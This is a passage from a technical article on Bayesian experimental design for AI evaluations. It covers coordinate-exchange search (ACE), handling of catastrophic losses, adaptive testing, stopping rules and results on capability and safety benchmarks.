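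The log-determinant criterion also ignores the decision, but Overstall, McGree and Drovandi offer a compromise that can handle other losses. They still simulate sets of results, but for each set they replace the inner sample with a normal distribution fitted at the peak of the posterior. A release decision could use that distribution to calculate the chance that an ability exceeds the threshold. In their pass-or-fail examples, their approximation typically took a third of the computing time of nested Monte Carlo and produced designs that were almost as good. The estimated losses were sometimes inaccurate, especially near the minimum, but they ranked the designs correctly.

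An evaluator can't be sure that an approximation is adequate without comparing it with something more accurate. The approximation is meant to avoid a full nested search, but computing a nested estimate for a few finished designs is feasible. At 20,000 by 20,000, each estimate takes 400 million terms, or about four seconds at the speed assumed above. If the design from the faster criterion does as well as the alternatives under the actual loss, there is less reason to run the longer search.

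### Two uses of a Gaussian process

The Gaussian process in ACE predicts a suite's expected loss, whereas one used as a response model predicts an AI model's scores. Adding a point to the expected-loss curve takes a little more simulation, and the noise in that point comes from the limited number of simulated results. Adding an observed score takes a real trial, and the noise comes from the AI model's own variability. A poor emulator may waste time or miss an improvement, but the fresh simulation will reveal many of its mistakes. Mistakes in the response model can be found only with real results, because the response model generates the simulated ones.

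A single search can use Gaussian processes for two purposes. In the acebayes sensor-placement example, one process describes how the measured quantity varies across the region, and ACE uses another to describe how the expected utility changes as one sensor moves. An evaluator could similarly use one process to describe a model's scores across a subject such as mathematics, and let ACE fit a second each time it evaluates moving a test within that subject.

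## Searching for a design one coordinate at a time

ACE needs several passes through a suite, because the best value of one setting depends on the others, which may change later in the same pass.

The time-horizon example shows this without any noise. With a horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6, the D-optimal design divides the trials equally between tasks of about 4.5 and 160 hours. Suppose the search starts with every trial on a 27-hour task and, for simplicity, moves each half of the trials as a single coordinate. The first pass moves the first half to 1.7 hours, the best length while the second half is still at 27 hours, and then moves the second half to 113 hours, the best length given the first half's new position.

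| Stage | First half of the trials | Second half of the trials | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 hours | 27 hours | 0% |
| After one pass | 1.7 hours | 113 hours | 94% |
| After two passes | 3.9 hours | 151 hours | 99.8% |
| After three passes | 4.4 hours | 159 hours | Almost 100% |

The 1.7-hour tasks were the best match for 27-hour ones, but they were too short once the second half had moved to 113 hours. The next pass corrected this.

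### The full procedure

In a real search the expected loss is noisy and there may be hundreds of coordinates. Overstall and Woods use this procedure:

1. Draw a random starting suite. They normally use a Latin hypercube, which spreads the values of each setting evenly over its range.
2. Take one coordinate, simulate the expected loss at 20 values of it, fit the emulator and propose the value with the lowest predicted loss.
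3. Simulate the current suite and the proposed one again, with 20,000 sets of results each. Calculate the probability that the proposal really has the lower expected loss, and accept it with that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other coordinate to complete a pass, and make 20 passes.
5. Add a copy of the trial whose repetition lowers the loss most, then remove the trial whose removal does least harm. Accept or reject the result with the same test, and repeat this step 100 times.
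6. Run the whole search from 20 different starting suites, estimate the expected loss of each final suite 20 times, and keep the suite with the lowest average.

In the drug-sampling example with 18 blood samples, step 5 merged near-identical trials and left 13 distinct sampling times. In an AI evaluation, three trials with allowances of 0.98, 1.00 and 1.03 million tokens might all end up with the same allowance. For a suite of 50 trials, each exchange compares 50 possible copies and then 51 possible removals.

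Two trials with the same task length can use different tasks. If the response model treats trials as independent, the evaluator should fill merged rows with different tasks of that length where possible. If the evaluation doesn't allow repeats, the evaluator can skip the merging step, as Overstall and Woods did when blood samples had to be at least 15 minutes apart.

### The acceptance test

Let *B* be the number of simulated results for each suite, *L̄*<sub>current</sub> and *L̄*<sub>new</sub> the two average losses, and *V* the variance of the individual losses, pooled over both suites. The program accepts the proposal with probability

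*p* = *T*( (*L̄*<sub>current</sub> − *L̄*<sub>new</sub>) / √(2*V*/*B*) )

where *T* is the cumulative distribution function of Student's *t* distribution with 2*B* − 2 degrees of freedom. With *B* = 20,000 this is practically a normal distribution. The denominator is the standard error of the difference. If the two averages are equal, the program accepts the proposal half the time. If the new average is lower by one standard error it accepts 84% of the time, and if it is lower by two, 98%.

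In the two-test example, one run of B had an expected loss 0.008 lower than two runs of A, and the standard error with 20,000 results was 0.014. Allowing for the noise in the averages, a program that had two runs of A would switch to B about 65% of the time, and a program that had B would switch to the worse suite about 35% of the time. Such mistakes do little harm when the suites are this close. Recording the posterior expected loss instead would make the right choice almost certain.

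Woods and colleagues also reduce the noise by trying both suites on the same simulated parameter values. A sample with unusually many unsafe models then raises both averages. In the two-test example, using the same values would by itself reduce the standard error from 0.014 to 0.012.

### When the emulator is wrong

Overstall and Woods demonstrate the test on the one-coordinate problem mentioned earlier, where a poor emulator proposed −1 instead of 1. In this problem, an experimenter will observe a single count, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean e<sup>*βx*</sup>. The experimenter chooses *x* between −1 and 1 and wants to learn *β*, whose prior is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The slope of the mean with respect to *β* is *x*e<sup>*βx*</sup>, and the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the Fisher information is

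(*x*e<sup>*βx*</sup>)<sup>2</sup> / e<sup>*βx*</sup> = *x*<sup>2</sup>e<sup>*βx*</sup>

The utility is the logarithm of this, 2 log|*x*| + *βx*. Averaging over the prior replaces *β* with 0.5, so the expected utility is 2 log|*x*| + 0.5*x*. It is 0.5 at *x* = 1, falls without limit as *x* approaches 0, then rises to −0.5 at *x* = −1. The best setting is therefore *x* = 1, with a lower peak at *x* = −1.

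With only two draws of *β* for each estimate, and separate draws at each point, the estimate at −1 is higher than the estimate at 1 about one time in six. When the emulator correctly proposes 1, the program will almost certainly accept it unless the current setting is already close to 1, where the probability is about a half.

When the emulator wrongly proposes −1 and the current setting is between −0.5 and 0.5, the program is likely to accept the proposal, which improves the design. Moving from 0.5 to −1, for example, raises the expected utility from −1.14 to −0.5. If the current setting is 1, the acceptance probability is zero. A bad emulator can therefore waste a step, but it is unlikely to make a good design worse.

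A search that only moved uphill in small steps from a negative value would get stuck at −1. ACE fits a new curve over the whole range on every pass, so it can jump from −1 to 1. This protects it only against local optima along a single coordinate, so it can still get stuck where an improvement requires changing several settings together, as in the earlier budget example.

### How much better the designs are

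The next table compares designs found by ACE with alternatives. All the figures come from simulations under the assumed response model, so they show how well the search works if that model is right.

| Experiment | Runs | Alternative design | Advantage of the ACE design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, four variables | 6 to 48 | Based on the normal approximation | Up to 20% more expected information, or up to 27% smaller expected posterior variance | Overstall and Woods |
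| Pass-or-fail, three variables | 16 | Based on the normal approximation | About 10% more expected information | Woods and colleagues |
| Counts, five variables | 6 | Based on the normal approximation | Almost none | Woods and colleagues |
| Paper helicopters | 4 | V-optimal | About 8% smaller expected posterior variance | Woods and colleagues |
| Choosing between four chemical models | 20 | Random starting design | Right choice 88% of the time instead of 81% | Overstall and colleagues |

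In the four-variable experiment, the gains were largest with the fewest runs. Five unknown parameters have to be estimated from six pass-or-fail results, so the posterior is far from normal. Designs that spread the runs evenly, without using the response model, did poorly on both measures.

The 16-run example, based on a food packaging study, has ten unknown parameters. Its ACE design put more runs at the extremes of the variables than the normal-approximation design did. Both designs were substantially better than a central composite design, a standard layout that uses no prior information. Much of the benefit in these examples therefore seems to come from using a response model and a prior, and the full simulation adds less.

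The helicopter experiment aims to predict flight time from rotor width, rotor length and tail length. A V-optimal design minimises the average variance of the predictions, calculated with a classical formula. In this experiment, it consists of two helicopters with extreme shapes, each built twice. The ACE design consists of four similar helicopters near one extreme, because such shapes carry more weight in the prediction loss. Its expected posterior variance was 11–12% smaller than that of two standard factorial designs. But testing four similar helicopters provides little evidence about whether the formula for flight time holds for other shapes, and an evaluator should check a suite of similar tasks for the same weakness.

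The chemical example is the closest to a release decision, because its loss is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. The experimenter sets the time and temperature of 20 reactions to find out which of four equations describes them. With a single start and no merging step, ACE reduced the rate of wrong choices from 19% for a random design to 12%. But a random design is a weaker baseline than the normal-approximation designs, so this result doesn't show how much the full simulation adds.

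### When the full search is worth running

These results suggest that a full Bayesian search is most worthwhile when trials are few and expensive. Suppose an evaluator plans 16 attempts at tasks costing $180 each, with four adjustable settings per trial. At the speed and prices assumed earlier, 20 complete searches would cost about $1 in computing, or about $100 if the program were a hundred times slower. If the better design provided as much information as two extra attempts, it would save $360.

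For a set of 500 multiple-choice questions, the same procedure would cost about $230 even with one adjustable setting per question, because there are more coordinates and each simulated result takes longer to process, whereas running the set once costs $5 at a cent per question. The normal approximation would probably give an almost equally good design with a fraction of the computing.

A large safety suite may be an exception, because the normal approximation can still be poor if nearly every trial ends without a failure. In that case, the evaluator could use the approximation to find a starting suite, then improve it with a short full search. Overstall and Woods did something similar in the four-variable experiment, starting from designs that would be best if every parameter equalled its prior mean.

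### Signs that a search has failed

The usual check is a trace plot, which shows the estimated loss of the current suite after each pass. If the line is still falling at the end, the search needs more passes. In a six-run pass-or-fail example, Overstall and colleagues found that the estimated loss levelled off after six or seven passes and that the merging step brought no further improvement.

A level line does not prove that the search found the best suite, so the evaluator also needs to check whether different starts reach similar losses. In a 12-run counting experiment, any design that sets every run to 1 or −1 is optimal. Overstall and colleagues found such designs both from a single start and from the best of ten, and the estimated utilities differed only by noise. In the six-run pass-or-fail example, restarts helped considerably because the first search had stopped at a poor local optimum.

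The number of starts needed depends on how often a single start leads to the best design. If one in seven does, 20 starts will find it about 95% of the time. If only one in a hundred does, 20 starts will miss it about 82% of the time, and they may all end at the same inferior loss.

ACE can fall slightly short of the best design. Overstall and Woods reprogrammed an older method for normal-approximation designs and compared it with ACE on the four-variable problem. The two methods performed almost equally well with 16 runs, but with 48 the older method's design was about 1% more efficient.

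Local optima can be much worse for some losses than for others. Huan and colleagues review proofs about exchange algorithms for linear models, in which the expected result is a weighted sum of the unknown parameters. When there are many more trials than parameters, the algorithms come close to the D-optimal design, but for A-optimality, the criterion that corresponds to squared error, local optima can be arbitrarily bad. These proofs are a reason to use more restarts with squared-error loss, although they do not cover ACE's noisy estimates or logistic models.

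Another warning sign is a search that finds a better design when given the wrong prior. *Q<sub>B</sub> Optimal Two-Level Designs for the Baseline Parameterization* (2024) reports that this sometimes happens with classical coordinate exchange. The wrong prior leads the search to a different region, which happens to contain a design that is better even under the right prior. The paper's extended algorithm searches under several priors, compares all the resulting designs under each prior, and restarts from any design that does better than the one found by searching under that prior. An evaluator who has already run ACE under several plausible priors or losses could make the same comparison with little extra computation.

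*Q<sub>B</sub>-Optimal Two-Level Designs* (2025) reports that coordinate exchange also has particular trouble when the best design has a special overall structure, and recommends comparing the search's results with known designs of that kind. For an AI evaluation, the evaluator could include some suites built by hand in the comparison, such as one with equal numbers of trials at three task lengths. If one of these has a lower expected loss than the best search result, the search has missed a better design.

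Designs with only one or two coordinates can be checked more directly. Overstall and Woods planned a follow-up to a 1935 experiment on beetles to estimate the dose of an insecticide that kills half of them, which is mathematically similar to estimating a 50% time horizon. They averaged over six possible response curves, weighted by how well each explained the original data. They simulated 10,000 random designs with one dose and 10,000 with two, and none did better than the designs from ACE.

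### Rare catastrophic losses

The acceptance test assumes that the simulated losses are roughly normally distributed. With 20,000 results per suite, moderate departures from normality should matter little, because the average of so many results is still close to normal. But the average can be far from normal if the loss is usually about 1 and very occasionally 10,000.

Suppose the current suite leads to a catastrophic release in one of every 50,000 simulations, and a proposed suite in one of every 10,000. Each catastrophe has a loss of 10,000, so catastrophes add 0.2 to the current suite's expected loss and 1.0 to the proposal's. The proposal reduces the loss from ordinary mistakes by 0.1, so its total expected loss is 0.7 higher. But if each suite is simulated 20,000 times, there is a 9% chance that no catastrophe occurs in either set. The estimated losses then reflect only the 0.1 improvement,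 and the program almost certainly accepts the proposal. Twenty passes through a suite with 200 coordinates involve 4,000 of these tests, so a 9% error rate could make the final suite much worse.

The test also responds weakly when a catastrophe does appear. One catastrophe with a loss of *K* raises the average by *K*/*B*, but it also raises the pooled variance to about *K*<sup>2</sup>/(2*B*), which makes the standard error about *K*/*B* too. The difference is therefore about one standard error, however large *K* is. If the proposal's simulations contain one catastrophe and the current suite's contain none, with equal ordinary losses, the program still accepts the proposal about 16% of the time.

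For losses that are always 0 or 1, acebayes offers a test that compares proportions. Woods and colleagues suggest a nonparametric test when the losses are not normally distributed. But a rank-based test would make this problem worse, because it would give a loss of 10,000 little more weight than a loss of 2.

A better remedy is to simulate the dangerous cases more often. Suppose the catastrophes come from a hidden fault that has a 1% chance of being present, and the proposed suite misses it 1% of the time. The evaluator could simulate 10,000 models with the fault and 10,000 without it, then weight the two averages by 1% and 99%. The simulations of the proposed suite would then contain about 100 catastrophes instead of about two.

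More simulation makes the average more precise but does not make the losses less variable. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) draws this distinction and uses an objective that includes both the mean and the variance of the utility. An evaluator who wanted extra protection against bad outcomes could do the same or assign a larger loss to catastrophes.

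### Other ways to search

Greedy selection starts with an empty suite and keeps adding the trial that helps most. If trials are independent given the model's properties, a trial adds less expected information gain to a larger suite. Huan and colleagues cite a proof that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for a suite of that size. When trials differ in price, the better of two greedy suites, one chosen by gain and the other by gain per dollar, achieves at least about 32% of the best possible gain within the budget.

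These are worst-case guarantees, and greedy selection often does much better. It also handles unordered items easily, so it suits large question banks. Choosing 100 questions from 5,000 takes about half a million estimates of the information gain, but a variant that evaluates only a random sample of the candidates at each step needs far fewer. The guarantees do not extend to a decision loss, for which the first few trials may have no value.

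Gradient-based methods adjust all the settings at once. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe coordinate exchange as one of several approaches that can be extremely slow because they need so many estimates of the information gain. A stochastic gradient method uses a small sample to estimate only which direction improves the design, then takes a small step in that direction. This works well for evaluation suites with many continuous settings, such as token allowances. Choosing between benchmarks or tool sets is harder because there is no small step from one to another, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues list discrete designs as an unsolved difficulty.

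*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Batch Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) improves a probability distribution over whole designs instead of a single design. Keeping many candidate designs may make the search less likely to settle on a poor local optimum, though the method still maximises information gain over continuous settings.

A trained design policy is a neural network that takes the results so far and chooses the next test. It is trained on simulated experiments, so most of the computing happens before the evaluation starts and each choice is then almost instant. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared several such policies with random designs and with fixed designs optimised by gradient methods. The eight tasks included locating hidden signal sources and timing drug measurements, and each method had 12 hours of training on the same type of chip.

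No method was best on every task. The fixed designs did well on several tasks, and one of the trained policies did worse than random on several. The ranking by information gain sometimes differed from the ranking by squared error, so the choice of loss matters for these methods too. The comparison did not include ACE, but how well the fixed designs did suggests that an evaluator should optimise a fixed suite as a baseline before training a policy.

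## Fixing the tests in advance or choosing them as results arrive

As published, ACE returns a complete suite before any results are in, so some of the planned trials may turn out to be pointless. An adaptive evaluation avoids this by using the results so far to choose each trial or batch of trials.

In the hacking example, three failures justified releasing the model without the extra safeguard. If the first attempt succeeds, the chance that the model is strong rises from 25% to 62.5%. Two failures after that would lower it only to 34%, and the safeguard can be dropped only if the chance is below 7.7%. An evaluator who runs the attempts one at a time can therefore stop at the first success. This always leads to the same decision as running all three attempts, so the expected loss is still 0.58, but it takes 2.47 attempts on average.

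Adapting can save more trials when the evaluator doesn't know how hard the items should be. Suppose the prior for a model's ability has a standard deviation of 1.5, and every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the prior mean. A model two standard deviations above the mean passes 95% of these items. Each trial then gives 18% as much information as a trial on a well-matched item, so reaching the same precision takes 5.5 times as many trials. Averaged over the prior, each trial gives 71% as much information, so the usual saving from adapting is much smaller.

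### The adaptive-testing loop

Computerised adaptive testing comes from human exams, like the IRT models it uses. The evaluator first estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from calibration models, then repeats a short cycle:

1. Estimate the ability of the model under test, starting from the prior.
2. Run the unused item that has the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate using all the results so far.
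4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

For example, suppose the prior for ability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all items have a discrimination of 1. The first item has difficulty 0, and the model passes it. The estimate of its ability, taken as the most probable value, rises to 0.40, so the next item should have a difficulty close to 0.40. A pass on that item raises the estimate to 0.74, and a failure lowers it to 0.07. If every item's difficulty matched the model's ability exactly, the standard error would fall below 0.3 after 41 items, or after 11 if the items had a discrimination of 2.

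Implementations differ in how they choose the first item. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, starts with a random item and uses the posterior mean as the estimate. Other systems start with the item that is most informative at the prior mean, so every model gets the same first item.

The loop plans only one trial ahead, and it relies on an ability estimate that may be far off when there are only a few results. Planning further ahead would mean working out the best next trial after every possible sequence of results, and 20 pass-or-fail trials have about a million possible sequences. The trained design policies described earlier are one way to approximate this planning.

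Like greedy selection, looking one trial ahead can fail with a decision loss, because when no single trial can change the decision, every trial has an expected benefit of zero. Fisher information avoids this problem because it is positive for every item with some discrimination, but it ignores the decision.

### What a fixed suite keeps

The main practical advantage of a fixed suite is that all its trials can run at once. A hundred one-hour attempts take about an hour in parallel, but more than four days if each has to wait for the previous result. That delay could matter when a developer has set a release date.

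A fixed suite also makes scores easier to compare, since every model answers the same questions. The adaptive loop gives weak models easy questions and strong models hard ones, so all of them may pass about half. The evaluator therefore has to report an estimated ability, or use it to predict the results on the questions that the model did not take. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 selected questions from a benchmark of 519, and the response model predicts an average pass rate of 80% on the other 419. The estimated score for the whole benchmark is then (50 + 335) / 519, or 74%, with 335 of the 385 passes predicted by the response model.

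A fixed suite is also easier to audit, because an auditor can check it before testing starts and rerun it afterwards. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive methods make results harder to compare and reproduce, and they stress the importance of complete logs of the items given to each model. The logs would also need to include the item parameters, because a small change in them could cause a rerun to select different items.

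Choosing items adaptively does not by itself bias a Bayesian analysis. If the response model is right, the posterior depends on which trials the evaluator ran and how they came out, not on why the evaluator chose them. Ordinary confidence intervals that assume a fixed number of trials lack this property.

### Redesigning between batches

A compromise is to divide the budget into a few batches. The evaluator designs the first batch with ACE, runs all its trials in parallel, and uses the posterior as the prior for designing the next. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> are the first batch and its results, the expected loss of a second batch *s*<sub>2</sub> is

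*L*(*s*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>) = ∫∫ ℓ *p*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *θ*, *s*<sub>2</sub>) *p*(*θ* | *y*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>) d*θ* d*y*<sub>2</sub>

This is the earlier formula with *p*(*θ* | *y*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>) in place of *p*(*θ*), assuming the two batches are independent once *θ* is known. ACE needs only random draws from the prior, so it can use draws from the posterior instead with no other change to the algorithm.

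In the time-horizon example, the evaluator assumed a horizon of 27 hours and chose tasks of 4.5 and 160 hours. Suppose a first batch has 20 attempts at each length, and the model succeeds in 12 of the short attempts and one of the long ones. The curve through those two success rates has a horizon of about 7 hours and a slope of 0.65. The D-optimal lengths for that curve are 1.3 and 36 hours, so a second batch at those lengths would suit the model's estimated ability better and probably cost much less. The best second batch would differ somewhat from this pair, because the first batch has provided information and the new curve is still uncertain. A search that starts from the posterior accounts for both.

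A single redesign can provide much of the benefit of adapting. In the ability example, items at the prior mean gave 71% of the maximum information on average. Redesigning after a first batch of ten trials would raise that figure to nearly 90% for the second batch. Each redesign adds a delay while the search runs, but the evaluator could shorten it by using more cores or by starting from the previous design.

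### Evidence from capability and safety benchmarks

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested the adaptive loop on six language models, at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. The researchers estimated the item parameters for six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models. They also estimated ability from randomly chosen items, to separate the effect of choosing items from the effect of the scoring method.

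| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank on a related benchmark | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between successive training points | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
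| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in predicting ranks came from scoring by ability, which an evaluator can also do with a fixed suite. Most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing the items adaptively. On the MMLU benchmark, the adaptive method did better on both measures than random sampling did with fifty times as many items.

The adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in an adaptive set compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU questions. A question with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination, so the adaptive method rarely selects it.

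These experiments suit adaptive testing unusually well because a model's ability changes so much during training that no fixed set of items can match its full range. An evaluator testing a finished model usually has a narrower prior on its ability and less to gain from adaptive testing.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applied the same loop to six safety benchmarks. The researchers repeatedly held out ten models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and compared the ranking of the ten on a few items with their ranking on the full benchmark. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The next table shows the fewest items with which adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90, and how the other methods did with the same number. The fixed subset is the one described earlier, built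 by adding the most useful item at each step.

| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
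| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Wherever adaptive selection reached 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items than the full benchmark. Fixed subsets needed slightly more items to reach the same level, but still 80% to 99.8% fewer than the full benchmark. Random selection did just as well on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 items. A fixed subset with items from every quarter of the difficulty range scored 0.91 on SafetyBench with 3,000 items, so the other methods had probably chosen items from too narrow a range.

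### Ranking models and estimating failure rates

Six items were enough to rank ten models on AIR-Bench, but they can't be used to establish how often any of those models fails. Even if the six were a random sample and a model handled all of them safely, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 39%. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores. If every model's failure rate were ten times as high, the ranking would stay the same, but a decision to release one of the models might change.

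The best items for ranking models can be poor at finding new dangers. When building fixed subsets, the safety researchers discarded items on which the earlier models gave nearly the same result. Such items do not help rank the models, but an evaluator would want to know if a new model complied with a request that every earlier model refused. A release evaluation should therefore keep some of these items, even though the response model gives them almost no information value.

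When most models are fairly safe, ability estimates help distinguish those with similar safety scores. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models handled more than 95% of items safely. Two models scored 95.7% and 99.9%, which means the first failed 43 times as often, and their estimated abilities differed by nearly five units. However, the evaluator must use the response model to convert an ability into a failure rate, and when rates are this low, a small error in the model's curve can change the estimated rate several-fold.

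### A production agent tested 574 times

Most studies of adaptive testing compare many models on public benchmarks. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, instead followed one AI agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers keep changing its model, prompts and tools, and test the changes on a benchmark of 519 questions, which takes about three hours to run in full.

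She and Lin had 574 runs from 52 days. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to estimate the item parameters, and the 287 later runs to test each method. This split by date resembles real use, where an evaluator has only past results. For each later run, they revealed the results on some of the questions, estimated the pass rate on all 519, and compared the estimate with the actual rate.

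They tried two adaptive methods, one of which used a single ability and the loop described above. The other used several abilities and the D-optimality criterion, which favours questions about whichever abilities are still uncertain. Their preferred fixed subset sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

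| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The adaptive method that modelled several abilities was the most accurate at every budget. The adaptive method that modelled only one was no better than random selection up to 75 questions, and clearly worse at 50. This is probably because it chose questions to measure that one ability precisely and then predicted all the other results from it, although the agent's results also depended on other abilities.

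Adding abilities to the model doesn't always help. Fluid Benchmarking also tried multidimensional models and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark. An evaluator should therefore compare both kinds of model on past results before relying on either.

She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent almost always passed or almost always failed. This was less accurate than random sampling. With about 69% of the questions run, the error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for random sampling at 67%.

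Despite these results, the team deployed the fixed subsets, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, and adaptive testing would have required extra software to choose questions and track each run. With a fixed subset, developers know the workload beforehand and can see which questions the agent starts failing after a change. However, fixed subsets needed more questions, as a fixed subset of 300 was roughly as accurate as 200 questions chosen adaptively.

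The fixed subsets also worked on other agents. She and Lin applied them unchanged to 299 runs of five other agent families, and the average error with 200 questions was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random selection. A 200-question subset based on only 14 runs from a single day had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as one based on all four weeks. She and Lin still recommend recalibrating after major changes and running the full benchmark from time to time.

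Their study measured errors in scores and rankings, but not how often each method would have missed a drop in performance or changed a release decision. An average error of one point is harmless if the agent is ten points above the required pass rate, but it could change the decision if the agent is only half a point above.

Fixed subsets can transfer much less well. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) ranked models on tasks such as summarising and translation, using about 2% of the items. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. In the main experiment, adaptive testing averaged 0.75, a fixed subset of the most discriminating items 0.71, and random selection 0.62.

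They then estimated the item parameters from OpenAI, Meta and Google models and ranked three models from other developers. The fixed subset ranked them perfectly on five of the nine combinations of task and scoring method. On two others its average was negative, at −0.27 and −0.33, while adaptive testing averaged 0.57 and 0.87. An evaluator could not have detected the problem from the fixed subset's results alone. These figures are rough because there were only three models to rank, but they suggest that adapting is most valuable when the model under test differs from the calibration models. Balkır and colleagues also calculate that their method saves enough to make up for the calibration only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

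### Deciding which items to repeat

So far, each item has had one attempt. When a model's answers vary between attempts, the evaluator can also adapt the number of attempts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this without calibration models, by giving each prompt its own pass rate with a beta prior. If the prior is Beta(*α*, *β*), the posterior after *r* passes in *n* attempts is Beta(*α* + *r*, *β* + *n* − *r*).

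The aim is to estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 90%. For each prompt, let *γ* be the posterior probability that its pass rate is below the threshold. The variance of the count is the sum of *γ*(1 − *γ*) over the prompts. The next attempt goes to the prompt where it is expected to reduce that sum most.

Suppose the prior is uniform and the model has passed the first of two prompts in all ten attempts and the second in five of ten. The pass rate on the first prompt still has a 31% chance of being below 90%, so another attempt at it is useful. The pass rate on the second has only about a 0.03% chance of being above 90%, so more attempts would be a waste, even though that pass rate is still very uncertain.

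Kher and colleagues compared this rule with giving every prompt the same number of attempts. The rule reached the same accuracy with 43–44% fewer attempts on two agentic benchmarks and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two chat models. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it didn't reduce the number of attempts when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. Nearly all the prompts seemed to be above that threshold, and each needed many attempts to confirm it. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the rule needed 54–84% fewer attempts.

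Repeated attempts also revealed problems that a single run would miss. On GAIA, a benchmark of web-search questions, the agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in one run, but it probably had a pass rate above 90% on only six. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. An attacker needs only one such request, and it would have little effect on the average refusal rate.

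### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rules set a target for precision. The optstop package, which Pilditch developed at AISI, stops testing when the credible interval for a score is narrower than a chosen width. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, which the package sets to 97% by default. The package applies the rule to repeated attempts at one item and to a whole group of items. It can also stop testing if the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the target.

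Pilditch tested the rule in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, using a target width of five percentage points. The rule removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores changed by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was largest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass-or-fail result. The rule needs the items to be in random order, so an evaluator can't simply add it to a loop that picks the most informative items first.

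A five-point interval is far too wide for rare failures. With a uniform prior and independent trials, 68 trials without a failure are enough to reach that width, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. A one-point interval takes 348 such trials. The package therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, but not when it is near 100%. A safety evaluator should therefore record a harmful response as a 1 and a safe one as a 0. Otherwise, the package would treat a model that is safe 99.9% of the time as a high performer and stop early.

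For a release decision, a precision target can also make the evaluator run too many trials. If a model needs a safeguard whenever it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts, and it succeeds in eight of the first ten, the evaluator doesn't need to find out whether the true rate is 70% or 90%. The evaluator should stop when no further batch would lower the expected loss by more than the batch's price. In the hacking example, stopping at the first success makes the three-trial plan worthwhile at prices up to 0.070 per trial, compared with 0.057 if all three trials must be run.

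*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) includes the price of testing in a different problem, choosing the best of many configurations, which are combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Each configuration gets a Gittins index, which is the score at which a guaranteed alternative would be exactly as attractive to the evaluator as paying for more tests of that configuration.

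Suppose a configuration has an estimated score of 0.70 and one batch of tests left, which will probably move the estimate by about 0.05 in either direction. The index is about 0.745 if the batch costs the equivalent of 0.005 in score, and about 0.783 if it costs 0.001. The index is higher for configurations that are promising, uncertain or cheap to test. The evaluator always tests the configuration with the highest index, and stops when that configuration has no tests left.

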